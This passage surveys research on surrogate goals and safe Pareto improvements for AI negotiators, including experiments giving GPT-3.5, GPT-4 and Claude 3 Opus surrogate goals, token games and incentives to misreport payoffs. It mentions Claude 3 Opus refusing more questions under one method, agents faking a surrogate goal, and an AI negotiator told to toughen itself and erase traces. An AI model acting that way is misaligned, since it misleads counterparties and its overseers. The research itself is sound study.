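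Treating the two costs as independent also makes the example pessimistic. Suppose their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because both depend mostly on how much Alice minds spending $100. Bob can then deflect 92% of threats with µ at 0.63 instead of 2, and the expected gap is 0.65 instead of 2.05. So Baumann's advice to pick a surrogate that resembles the original threat would cut the bargaining loss by about two thirds here.

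### When the threatener is unsure what the target cares about

Even when no costs are private, Alice may find it harder to judge how much Bob's agent minds burned money than how much he minds bad publicity. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) models this by giving each goal a vulnerability, a single number that combines how much the target cares, how costly the threat is to carry out, and how third parties would react. The threatener has an estimate of each vulnerability, and both sides know how uncertain her estimates are. She threatens the surrogate if that gives her higher expected utility than threatening the original goal.

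If her utility rises in a straight line with vulnerability, only the averages matter, and a tiny advantage is enough to attract her. The trouble starts when a threat against an invulnerable target would be a disaster for her, while extra vulnerability beyond some point helps her little. Baumann captures this with the utility function 1 − 1/x, where x is the vulnerability, and assumes that her estimates follow a lognormal distribution, which is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. She then prefers the surrogate only if

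µs − σs²/2 > µi − σi²/2,

where µ and σ² are the mean and variance of the logarithm of vulnerability, for the surrogate goal (s) and the initial goal (i).

Suppose Alice knows exactly how vulnerable Bob's business is, so σi is 0. If σs is 1, the surrogate has to be more than 2.7 times as vulnerable as the business on average before she switches, and if σs is 2, about 55 times. Bob can probably raise the average more easily than he can reduce her doubt, but Baumann notes that raising it makes his loss of bargaining power worse. Baumann also says it isn't clear that real threateners have preferences of this shape. With a utility function of √x, which is less averse to weak targets, 1.3 times would be enough when σs is 1.

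### What each side gains by lying

Bob might ask Alice how much burning money would cost her and adjust his surrogate goal accordingly. Suppose burning $100 costs her the same as spending $100 on ads, but she claims it costs her as much as $125 of ads because she can deduct ads from her taxes but not burned banknotes. If Bob believes her, his agent will treat the burning of $80 as equal to $100 of ads. Alice's threat then costs her $20 less, and with α at 0.5, Baumann's formula gives her an extra $5 in the negotiation.

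A threatener whose burned money really does cost her 25% more would say the same thing, and she would go back to the ads if Bob refused to adjust. Exaggerating the cost by x earns a threatener αx/2, whatever her true costs are. Every type therefore claims the highest cost that Bob might believe, so he learns nothing by asking. Baumann imagines threateners explaining surrogate goals to future targets and helping to set them up, in exchange for slightly friendlier terms.

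Bob's own temptation is bigger. Suppose his agent gives in to a $100 ad threat half the time, and Alice has committed to carrying out her threat whenever the agent refuses. Without a surrogate goal, Bob loses $200 when he leaves the market and $300 when she runs the ads, or $250 on average. With a sincere surrogate goal, he loses $100 on average, because the refusals no longer hurt him. If he only pretends to have one and Alice believes him, his agent can refuse every time, and he loses nothing.

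All targets would therefore like to claim a surrogate goal, including those that wouldn't defend it, so the claim alone is no evidence of sincerity. If Alice doesn't believe Bob, she goes back to threatening the ads, and he loses $250 as before. Baumann finds this reassuring, since a target whose sincere goal is disbelieved still reacts normally to threats against what it originally valued. But this holds only if the target hasn't changed those reactions. If Bob has made his agent less willing to give in to ad threats to push Alice towards burning money, her disbelief could leave him worse off than if he had done nothing.

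A sincere target could try to show that it cares, perhaps by paying to stop other people from burning money, but that would waste resources on something Bob never valued. An agent that has already adopted the goal would rather keep it secret, because advertising it attracts threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building AI systems with the surrogate goal from the start. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Bob's agent could use one to prove that it has the surrogate goal without revealing how it would respond to a particular threat.

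Threateners may judge an agent by what is typical of agents like it, without looking at the agent itself. Baumann observes that in a fight, your opponent expects a punch in the face to hurt you because it hurts people in general. If you announce that you would much rather take that punch than a light tap on the chest, he will ignore you. Alice may likewise rely on what she knows about business agents in general. If hardly any of them care about burned money, Bob's agent will have trouble convincing her that it does, even though it is sincere. Threateners would take surrogate goals for granted only after a large share of companies had adopted similar ones.

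### Concession equivalence

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a version of surrogate goals that doesn't require the agent to acquire a new goal. Alice cares about how often Bob's agent gives in. The agenda calls a policy concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that costs the threatener very slightly more to carry out. More generally, the second threat can cost some fixed multiple of the first. With a cost ratio of 1.25, Bob's agent responds to a threat to burn $80 as it would to a threat to buy $100 of ads.

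When the ratio is barely above 1, Alice slightly prefers the surrogate threat and has almost no reason to change her demand. Failed threats no longer harm Bob and hurt Alice slightly less, so both gain. The agenda calls this an approximate SPI, because Alice might still raise her demand in proportion to her small gain.

Bob can also use the ratio to deal with Alice's story about taxes. He can fix the ratio in advance, have his agent count banknotes and advertising invoices, and ignore anything she says about her costs. At a ratio of 1.1, a threatener whose costs are really equal saves about $9 on a $100 threat and can't save more by lying. But a threatener who really loses 25% more by burning money will stick to the ads. The definition refers to the threatener's actual costs, which Bob can only partly observe, so choosing the ratio is much like choosing µ in Baumann's model and involves the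 same trade-off.

The agenda itself recommends a higher ratio for another reason, to compensate threateners for the risk that the agent won't respond as promised. Suppose that Bob's departure is worth $200 to Alice and that, as before, his agent gives in to a threat of $100 of ads half the time. Threatening the ads earns her $50 on average (half of $200, minus half of $100). If she is 90% sure that the agent treats burned money the same way, and thinks that it otherwise never gives in, she expects it to give in 45% of the time. She will then prefer the surrogate threat only if she has to burn less than about $73, a ratio of 1.38. If she is 80% sure, she has to burn less than $50, a ratio of 2. If she is only 50% sure, no ratio is high enough, because even a threat that costs her nothing would be no better than the ads.

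If Bob's agent is sincere and he sets the ratio at 2, the compensation also makes threatening him more profitable. Alice's average profit rises from $50 to $75, and people who wouldn't have bothered to threaten him before may start.

Changing only the agent's responses may also avoid a problem with real surrogate goals, because an agent that merely follows a concession-equivalent policy has no new goal to protect. An agent that truly dislikes the burning of money has a reason to protect that goal too, by adopting a second surrogate for the first. The Effective Altruism Foundation warns that this could continue, and each new surrogate would have to be more attractive to threaten than the last. If each round reduced the spending needed for the same pressure by a factor of 1.25, then after three rounds Alice could exert the pressure of $100 in ads by spending about $51. Baumann suggests that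 the agent commit to keeping its modified goals, for instance by valuing them for their own sake, though he isn't sure how to build that in.

### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to get language models to respond in this way, using burned money as the surrogate. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive entry in its business directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and the researchers filtered and corrected them by hand.

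The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers and compared how often a model with the surrogate goal gave in to threats to burn money with how often the unmodified model gave in to ordinary threats.

The researchers first had to create a sensible baseline. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made equal treatment trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. They therefore wrote long instructions with examples of threats to resist and threats to take seriously. So the results show how well a method copies a given pattern of concessions, but little about how these models would bargain without such instructions.

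The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. A second method used scaffolding, meaning code that calls the model several times. In the first call, the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote that threat as the corresponding ordinary threat in a second call, then answered the rewritten version in a third call with a fresh context.

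Separating the calls addresses Bob's incentive to fake the goal, which can also influence his agent. If a single call includes both the surrogate threat and the explanation of surrogate goals, the model can infer that refusing wouldn't harm the user, and so may give in less. The third call contains neither, so if the first two steps work perfectly, the response must match the response to a real threat.

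The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the simplest variant, they paired each surrogate threat with answers that GPT-3.5 itself had given to the ordinary threat. Although those answers never mentioned burned money, training on them worked well, and better than training on answers from the stronger GPT-4.

Fine-tuning did slightly better than the three-step method, and prompting alone did worst. The order was the same across the models, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Prompting alone also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while the other two methods had almost no effect on those responses.

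To look for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning without anyone making a threat, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash. A good surrogate goal should not change the model's choices in these scenarios. By the researchers' rough conversion, the three-step method shifted choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting shifted them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it didn't, and fine-tuning shifted them by about 9. Prompting alone also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because Claude 3 Opus refused more questions. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on those tests.

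Small differences in how an agent responds to the two threats matter to the threatener. Oesterheld and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the two rates of giving in, and explain that a value of 0.001 would mean a difference of about 3 percentage points. Suppose Bob's agent gives in to $100 of ads 50% of the time but to burning $100 only 47% of the time. With $200 at stake, the surrogate threat earns Alice $41 on average instead of $50, and Bob would need a cost ratio of about 1.2 to make up for it. If the agent instead gave in 53% of the time, she would switch without any discount. The squared measure treats these two errors alike, so an owner choosing a ratio would also need to know the direction of the error.

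The experiments included no threateners, so they show that an owner can produce roughly the right behaviour, but not that a threatener would believe in it. The methods also differ in what Alice could check. With the three-step method, she could read the code and prompts, run her own test threats through each step, and see whether the translations were fair. She would also learn exactly which threats count. The detection prompt accepts only threats to literally burn banknotes that belong to the threatener, so a threat to waste money in some other way would fail. With a fine-tuned model, she could examine only the weights and the model's answers to test questions, and she couldn't be sure that it would answer the same way in a real dispute.

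The scenarios were also simpler than most real disputes. Each surrogate threat had one obvious counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could also respond to negative ads by running positive ones, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burned money is. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would add a threatener to the experiment.

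## Agreements that preserve the game instead of asking for reports

Bob couldn't choose the best surrogate goal without knowing Alice's costs, and asking her about them was useless. Under some other agreements, neither side has to say what it expects from a conflict. The two sides play a new game with the same strategic structure as the old one but better payoffs, so each can act as it would have in the old game. But they still have to know the payoffs, and either side may misstate its own.

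### Why players would lie about what they expect

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing the earlier game of Chicken, with payoffs of 5 for a player who dares alone and 1 for the other, 3 each if both swerve, and −9 each if both dare and crash. If each dares with probability 1/6, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each gets 2.67 on average. If they both expected to play this way, they should agree to toss a coin to decide who dares, which gives each an average of 3.

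Now suppose a mediator asks Alice and Bob what they expect, in order to propose a deal that both prefer. Whatever Alice thinks, she has reason to answer that she will dare and Bob will swerve. The mediator would then have to offer her at least 5, and if the talks fail and Bob believes her, his best response is to swerve. Bob has the same reasons to answer that he will dare and Alice will swerve. No deal can give both of them 5, because their payoffs never add up to more than 6.

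An SPI can be chosen without settling which equilibrium the players will choose, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider probably impossible to do in general. In an example from their paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, someone must choose which of several games Alice and Bob will play. One is a version of Chicken with an extra action that is always worse than another. A second game has the same structure once that action is removed, but every payoff x becomes 2x + 4, which is better for both players in every outcome. Under the two assumptions behind SPIs, Alice and Bob would crash in the second game exactly when they would have crashed in the first, so the second game is the better choice.

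### A token game for Chicken

Alice and Bob can create a better game by playing a token game and committing to turn its result into real actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with Chicken with Concede, in which Bob has a third action, conceding, that gives Alice 8 and him 0 whether she dares or swerves. Bob would never concede by default, because swerving always gives him at least 1. But the total payoff is 8 when he concedes and at most 6 otherwise.

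In the token game, Alice and Bob each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same time. They have committed in advance to do the following (Alice's payoff comes first):

| What they write | Payoffs in Chicken | Token payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice "dare", Bob "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Alice dares, Bob concedes, and she pays him 3 |
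| Alice "swerve", Bob "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Alice dares, Bob concedes, and she pays him 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Alice dares, Bob concedes, and she pays him 4 |
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A random draw makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12 |

Each token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The same formula applies to averages, so a player who expects E from Chicken expects E/2 + 2.5 from the token game. This is at least as good as E for any E up to 5, the most anyone can expect. Without revealing which kind of player they are, a player who is certain of winning can therefore agree and lose nothing, and one who expects 2.67 can agree and raise that to 3.83.

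If both players write "dare", the result has to remain painful. Suppose Alice and Bob agreed to get 4 each in that case too. Writing "dare" would then be better whatever the other wrote, so both would do it and get 4. But a player who expected 5 from Chicken would refuse to take part, and the two would be back to arguing about expectations. Because the players have a total of at most 8 to share, no token game that treats them alike can give each player more than −2 for a crash without giving the winner less than 5.

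### A player who misstates her payoffs

Alice and Bob must know each other's payoffs to draw up such a table, because they have to establish that Bob wouldn't concede by default and choose payments that preserve the structure of the game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Asymmetric Chicken shows what can go wrong. It is ordinary Chicken without the option to concede, except that Alice gets 6 when she dares and Bob swerves. That outcome has the highest total payoff, 7. In the token game, Alice's payoffs become 0.8 times the original plus 1.2, and Bob's stay the same. For example, if Alice writes "swerve" and Bob writes "dare", she dares, he swerves, and she pays him 4. She ends up with 2 instead of 1, and he still gets 5.

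The crash becomes −6 for Alice and stays at −9 for Bob. One way to produce these payoffs is a random draw in which both dare 88% of the time, and Alice dares while Bob swerves the other 12%. The draw gives Alice −7.2 and Bob −7.8 on average, so Bob also pays Alice 1.2 to bring the payoffs to −6 and −9.

Now suppose a crash would really cost Alice only 4, but she reports a crash payoff of −9. Under the same arrangement, a token crash gives her

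0.88 × (−4) + 0.12 × 6 + 1.2 = −1.6.

If Alice had been honest, the formula would have given her 0.8 × (−4) + 1.2 = −2. The two sides could have reached that value with a 90% chance of a real crash and a payment of 1 from Bob. Lying gets Alice a slightly lower chance of a real crash and a slightly larger payment.

The token game then no longer matches the game Alice originally faced. In the original, she did best to dare whenever she thought Bob's chance of daring was below 37.5%. In the token game, that threshold rises to 40%. The agreement is therefore no longer safe for Bob. His payoff for each outcome hasn't changed, but Alice may now dare where she would have swerved, which could lower his payoff by 2 if he swerves and by 14 if he dares.

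However, the lie also makes Alice look more afraid of a crash. A player with a crash payoff of −9 would dare only if she thought there was less than a 23% chance that Bob would. Bob may conclude that she is likely to swerve, and dare more often. Suppose Alice always dares and Bob would have dared 20% of the time. Her lie then earns her 0.08 on average, but this gain disappears if Bob becomes just over one percentage point more likely to dare.

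Whether Alice wants to overstate or understate how much a crash hurts her depends on how they produce the token crash. If they made payments that brought her down to −6 instead of actually crashing, claiming −9 would lower her payoff by 4 whenever both wrote "dare". She would then want to understate the harm, which would also make her look tougher, so the two incentives would reinforce each other.

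### Burning money, payments and bets

There isn't always a token game that improves on the original. An outcome's payoffs have to stay the same if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Each player's payoffs can only change according to a straight-line formula, so if two different payoffs for a player can't change, none of that player's payoffs can. In ordinary Chicken, three outcomes have payoffs that can't change, because every outcome except the crash has the maximum total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study three additional kinds of commitment that can make more improvements possible.

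The players can promise to burn some of their own gains. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, an outcome gives Alice 4 and Bob 0, and Alice can't get more unless Bob does too. If Bob's payoff for this outcome rose, however, the game would no longer match the original. The players therefore commit to an alternative worth 5 to each, and Bob burns his 5. Alice gains 1 and Bob still gets 0.

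With two players, burning makes an SPI possible in two cases. In the first, every outcome they might reach by default leaves room for improvement. In the second, only one pair of payoffs leaves no room for improvement, and that pair gives one player the highest of at least two different payoffs they could get by default. If no SPI was possible without burning, burning can help only one of the players.

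Payments are more useful. If no outcome that the players might reach by default has the highest total in the game, they can always switch to one that does and share the extra, as in Chicken with Concede. If some default outcomes already have the highest total, an SPI requires that at least one player get the same payoff in all of them. That payoff must be the highest or lowest the player could get by default, and the player's other default outcomes must include a different payoff. Asymmetric Chicken meets this condition because the only outcome with the highest total, 7, gives Alice 6, her highest payoff. Ordinary Chicken doesn't, because the outcomes with the highest total, 6, give each player 1, 3 or 5.

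An outside bettor can help even in ordinary Chicken. Before playing, Alice and Bob sell the bettor a security and split the price equally. Whatever they then write on their papers, both actually swerve, and they make payments that give them their original Chicken payoffs. If both wrote "dare", each pays 12 to the security's holder, which leaves each with −9. Otherwise the security pays nothing. If the buyer believes that each writes "dare" one time in six, the security is worth 24 × 1/36, or 0.67. Alice and Bob then each get 0.33 on top of their usual payoffs, and their average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows.

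The security's value can never fall below zero, so even a cautious buyer should pay something for it unless a crash seems impossible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such a scheme works in almost any game whose total payoff can vary, provided the bettor gives every default outcome some chance. However, they assume that players can make payments of any size. An agent that couldn't pay 12 after a crash couldn't credibly sell the security.

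The sale also gives the players a reason to make bad outcomes more likely. Suppose that before the sale, Alice commits to writing "dare" and the bettor finds out, while Bob still dares one time in six. The price rises from 0.67 to 4. Alice's average payoff rises from 3 to 4.67, while Bob's falls from 3 to 1.33, half his expected payoff in ordinary Chicken.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore require that the players commit to nothing before the sale except the token game. The bettor may buy the security but must not otherwise influence the players. This restriction has to prevent players from buying the security through a front, because if Alice secretly owned it, a token crash would give her 15 instead of −9. The players also must not learn anything from the price. Bob could infer from a high price that someone expects a crash, so a third party has to keep both the money and the amount hidden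 until the players have played.

If no bettor is willing to estimate the chance of a crash, two pairs of players with separate games can swap securities. Each pair then pays the other what it would have owed a bettor, and nobody has to price anything.

To see how often these methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. A single fixed deal was an SPI in 7.5% of the games. Ordinary token games provided an SPI in 9.0%, token games with burning in 10.6%, and token games with payments in 46.3%. Changing what representatives want, as in the desert example, worked in 6.4% of games, or 12.1% with payments.

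The 46.3% includes games where the payments could benefit only one player, which made up about 33% of all games. Both players could gain in only about 13%. The payoffs were random numbers, while real conflicts often have an obvious, less harmful alternative, so these percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often AI agents could use them.

### Choosing between several improvements

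Chicken with Concede has many possible token games. Alice and Bob could add 1 to every payoff instead of halving it and adding 2.5, or they could add 2 to all of Alice's payoffs and nothing to Bob's. All of these are SPIs, so the players have to agree on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents may insist on different SPIs and so recreate the bargaining problem that SPIs were meant to solve. Even then, some programs that renegotiate can guarantee each side a minimum.

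The choice again depends on what each player expects. Anyone who expects more than 3 from Chicken prefers adding 1 to every payoff, and anyone who expects less prefers the version that makes the crash much less harmful. Suppose Alice expects 2.67. She would gain 1.17 from the less harmful crash, but she can claim to be certain of getting 5, say she gains nothing from this version, and hold out for the one that adds 2 to her payoffs. This is less dangerous than the original disagreement, because every option is better than no agreement, but if neither side gives way, they will play ordinary Chicken.

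In the random games, this problem was much more common with payments. Without payments, when both players could gain from changing what their representatives wanted, they had the same favourite SPI about 97% of the time. For token games with payments, the figure was about 37%, because payments let one player take more of the gains at the other's expense. Sauerberg and Oesterheld calculated these figures as if each player knew how much every SPI was worth to the other. In practice, those values depend on private beliefs, which the players may misreport.

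### Letting a formula choose

The agents could use a formula to choose the SPI. The Nash bargaining solution, which Baumann used to estimate the cost of a surrogate goal, is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. But calculating it requires each side's utilities, including its attitude to risk, and either side may misreport those.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of the European Union negotiating with a country that wants to join. They must agree on a tariff t between 0 and 1 on the country's imports from the EU. The country wants a high tariff and the EU wants a low one, but both prefer any deal to none. If neither minds risk, their utilities are t and 1 − t, and the product of their utilities is largest at t = 1/2. If the country is risk-averse, with utility √t, the formula gives a tariff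 of only 1/3. The country benefits most from the first small increases in the tariff, so a further increase adds little to the product.

| | The EU claims not to mind risk | The EU admits to minding risk |
|---|---|---|
| The country claims not to mind risk | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The country admits to minding risk | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each side does better by claiming not to mind risk, whatever the other claims. Another standard formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Caution hurts a country less under this rule, but a country that admits to being cautious still ends up with a tariff of 0.38.

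In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) found this incentive more generally. If everyone knows which outcomes each side prefers and only attitudes to risk are private, each side's best strategy under the Nash formula is to claim as much tolerance for risk as it can. When there is a single good to divide, both do this and get half each. So if Alice and Bob used the formula to divide the money from an outside bettor, they would get the equal split that Sauerberg and Oesterheld prescribe. But if Bob's code revealed that he was averse to risk while Alice could hide her attitude, he might get only a third.

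The problem is harder when there are several things to divide and preferences are private, because no single lie is best against every report the other side might make. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that there are equilibria in which two agents lie but each still gets what it would have chosen if both had received equal budgets and bought what they wanted at market prices. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends this to agents who start with different goods, to larger groups, and to any formula that, judging by the reports, wastes nothing and leaves nobody worse off than without a deal.

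Kıbrıs also warns that lying can lead to wasteful results and suggests that a planner could avoid them by accepting only reports of linear utilities, in which each additional unit of a good is worth the same as the last. Such reports leave out risk aversion, and agents can lie only about how much they value one good relative to another. That might work for dividing goods between AI agents, but for a choice between SPIs it would leave out the hardest part, because how much an agent gains depends on how it expects the original conflict to go.

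### Proposals from a third party

If payoffs are private, a third party could propose an SPI without asking the agents to report them. The agreement would take effect only if both agents accepted it. Suppose Alice and Bob are about to clash over a market worth $900. The clash would leave Alice with nothing. It would also leave Bob with nothing, unless he has a secret backer who would make the clash worth $600 to him. There is a 10% chance that he has one.

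The third party could offer a fair coin toss for the market, worth $450 to each. Alice accepts, but Bob refuses if he has a backer, so they still clash 10% of the time. The third party could instead offer a lottery that Bob wins two thirds of the time. This is worth $600 to him and $300 to Alice, and both accept even if Bob has a backer. The designer therefore has to choose between fairness and preventing every clash. Alice would prefer the coin toss, which gives her $405 on average even counting the clashes.

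Bob can't change the proposal by lying, because the third party never asks him anything. But if he expects further disputes, he may refuse a coin toss he would otherwise accept, hoping to look as if he has a backer and get a better offer next time.

The third party could instead collect private reports and design an SPI to fit them, without telling either side in advance how it would treat each outcome. This approach could suit more types of agent. But it would bring back the incentive to misstate payoffs, and keeping the design secret would only make it harder for Alice to work out which lie would benefit her.

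### Promises that others can check afterwards

All of these agreements depend on the players keeping their promises. In the desert example, each parliament had to convince the other that its commission acted on altered values, which requires looking inside the commission's decision-making. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. Courts could enforce these promises, or players might keep them to protect their reputations. The players can also make their own decisions, so they don't need representatives or readable code.

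The simplest promise of this kind is to give up certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. Anyone can see if a player breaks it. But giving up an action doesn't always leave a game with the same structure and better payoffs. In large games, checking whether any combination of such promises would do so can take an impractical amount of computing. An efficient method exists for token games whose results can be lotteries over real outcomes.

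Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example of such a token game that needs no payments. Two countries dispute part of a sea route opened by melting ice. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole route, including the other's waters, and can either send its navy to back the claim or merely announce it. By default, they claim only the disputed part, because a country that alone claimed the other's waters would face international outrage. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. They get 2 each if both make announcements and −10 each if both send navies.

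The token game multiplies these payoffs by 0.6 and adds 2. If one country's token is "navy" and the other's is "announcement", they should get 5 and 2. To produce this, both claim the whole route, and a lottery decides which of them may send its navy. The country that chose "navy" wins the lottery two thirds of the time. The winner of the lottery gets 8 and the loser gets −1, which gives the right averages. If both tokens are "navy", each should get −4, and a coin toss decides whether both really send their navies or both make announcements. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table lists −5.5 for this case, which doesn't fit their formula.)

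An observer can check every step of this, but not the payoffs that the countries used to design the token game. The countries can use cryptography to lock in their tokens before seeing each other's, and a public source of random numbers to run the lottery. Everyone can then see which navy sails. Likewise, in Asymmetric Chicken, a court could confirm that Bob paid Alice 1.2 after a token crash, but it couldn't tell from anything she did whether she would have lost 9 or 4 in a real crash.

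Players who can prove what they would have done by default don't need a token game. They can promise to replace each default outcome with a better one, without preserving the structure of the game. An SPI then exists whenever at least one outcome they might reach by default can be improved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld admit that such proof is a lot to ask, but suggest that a player could provide it if everyone knew the player was going to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. Most players have no such outside record of their default strategy and would need another way to prove it.

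## Harder demands made because conflict has become cheaper

Sauerberg and Oesterheld expect players to treat a token game like the original, but their argument covers only what players do once they face the token game. A player who knows in advance that conflict will be softened if talks fail can choose a tougher strategy before they begin. For example, the agent negotiating over a successor's values might raise its demand from 50% to 65%.

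Economists call this moral hazard. According to *Autodeleveraging* (2025), it arises when one party's actions affect a risk, another party bears some of the harm, and that other party can't fully observe or control those actions. For example, people may take less care once they have insurance, so an insurer can't cover the whole loss and still keep its customers as careful as before. An agreement to soften conflict insures both sides against a breakdown in talks. Taking less care here means making excessive demands, which harm the other side in the negotiation.

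Suppose Alice is deciding how much of a $1,000 market to demand from Bob. There is a 90% chance that he accepts a demand for $500 and a 70% chance that he accepts a demand for $600. We assume these chances stay the same throughout. If he refuses, they fight and both get nothing. Alice expects $450 from demanding $500 and $420 from demanding $600, so she demands $500, and Bob also expects $450.

Now they agree that a surrogate outcome worth $300 to each will replace the fight. For either demand, both do better with the agreement than without it, so it is an SPI. But Alice now expects $480 from demanding $500 and $510 from demanding $600. She raises her demand, talks fail three times as often, and Bob expects only $370. Without the agreement, a $600 demand would have left him with even less ($280), but Alice would have demanded only $500.

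### The caravan and the bandits

The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research on surrogate goals includes a 2021 report by Vojta Kovařík, who illustrates the problem with a merchant and some bandits. The merchant sends a caravan through a forest with goods that will earn $10. The bandits can ambush it and demand a share, or leave it alone and forage. Food costs each side $1, except that foraging bandits don't need to buy any. If the caravan gives in, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods and the two sides split the other $8. If it resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides. The payoffs are as follows, with the merchant's first:

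| | Bandits demand a share | Bandits leave the caravan alone |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 9, 0 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the bandits demand a share and the caravan gives in. In others, the bandits stay away because the caravan would resist at least 60% of the time. Kovařík takes the first as the default because people would have little reason to become bandits if they never ambushed anyone.

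The two sides could agree that the bandits will leave their weapons at home and the caravan will treat an unarmed ambush like an armed one. If the caravan gives in, they split the full $10 and each has $4 left after paying for food, so (4, 4) replaces (3, 3). If the caravan resists, it keeps everything and gets 9, while the bandits still pay for food and get −1, so (9, −1) replaces (−2, −2). Both sides do better in each case, which makes this an SPI.

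But the merchant also chooses the caravan's instructions, and the bandits' leader chooses whether to sign. If the caravan is always willing to sign and the bandits always attack, they face this game:

| | Bandits stay armed | Bandits sign and go unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant tells the caravan to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Merchant tells the caravan to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Signing is better for the bandits whatever the merchant does. Since he can count on them to sign, he tells the caravan to resist and gets 9 instead of 4. This is the only equilibrium. Nobody gets hurt, but the bandits' payoff has fallen from 3 to −1 because they joined an arrangement meant to leave everyone at least as well off.

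### When the bandits can respond

Bandits who expect to lose money may give up banditry. If they can earn 1 by farming instead, then in equilibrium the merchant orders resistance and nobody attacks, with payoffs of (9, 1), a result few people would object to.

However, the same thing can happen to people who provide a useful service. Kovařík replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. The payoffs stay the same, except that a merchant who sends a caravan after the rangers have left gets −1. If the rangers expect the caravan to refuse to pay, they become farmers, so the merchant stays at home and the payoffs are (0, 1). Both sides would have been better off with (3, 3), but the agreement that made their disputes harmless has ended the relationship that benefited them.

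If the same merchant and bandits meet repeatedly, they may be able to sustain (4, 4), because the bandits can threaten to go back to using weapons if the caravan ever resists. A merchant who resists once gains 5 on that trip but then gets at most 3 instead of 4 on each later one, so he loses overall if there are more than five later trips. This is only one of the repeated game's many equilibria, though.

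The bandits might also have to decide first, in a way the merchant can see or predict. If they go unarmed, he will order the caravan to resist, and the bandits will get −1. If they stay armed, he will order it to give in, and they will get 3. They therefore refuse to sign, and both sides miss out on the (4, 4) they could have had if the merchant had been able to promise not to change his instructions.

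### Why the change is hard to detect

The bandits could protect themselves if they could compare the caravan's instructions with the ones it would have had if such agreements didn't exist. But the merchant can toughen the instructions without leaving a trace, for example by telling an AI negotiator to make itself more aggressive and erase any sign that it had done so.

The merchant could also leave his existing negotiators unchanged and choose tougher ones in future. Because failed talks now do less harm, a tough negotiator's record will look better than it used to, and the merchant may come to prefer such negotiators without realizing that the agreement is the reason.

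Toughness can even spread without anyone choosing it. Kovařík considers a large population where merchants and bandits meet at random and more successful strategies become more common. Bandits who sign do better than those who don't, so signing spreads. If a fraction ε of bandits are still armed, a caravan that always resists earns 9(1 − ε) − 2ε on average, while one that always gives in earns 4(1 − ε) + 3ε. Resisting is therefore more profitable once more than half of the bandits are unarmed. Toughness could spread in the same way among companies that use AI negotiators if those with tougher systems outcompeted the rest.

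The wording of the caravan's promise also matters. The caravan could promise to respond to unarmed bandits as it responds to armed ones. If its merchant has ordered it to resist everybody, it keeps that promise by resisting unarmed bandits too. A stronger promise would be to work out what the caravan would do if every ambush were armed, and to do that even when the bandits are unarmed. Under this promise the caravan gives in and the bandits get 4, so they should accept only this version. Kovařík agreed but said he had no idea how anyone could make such a commitment. A world without these agreements might have had such a different history that it would be unclear who "the same merchant" was.

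### Replies to the objection

Oesterheld replied that he and other researchers already knew about this problem. Kovařík agreed that it wasn't new, but they disagreed about how often it would arise in practice. Oesterheld thought it was easy to find situations where a player could keep its bargaining strategy unchanged.

In one example, both sides send lawyers to negotiate under contracts that pay each lawyer in proportion to the payoffs of the softened game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about the surrogate outcome, but they still earn the most by playing as if it mattered. Even if a client begs his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer has a financial reason to ignore him.

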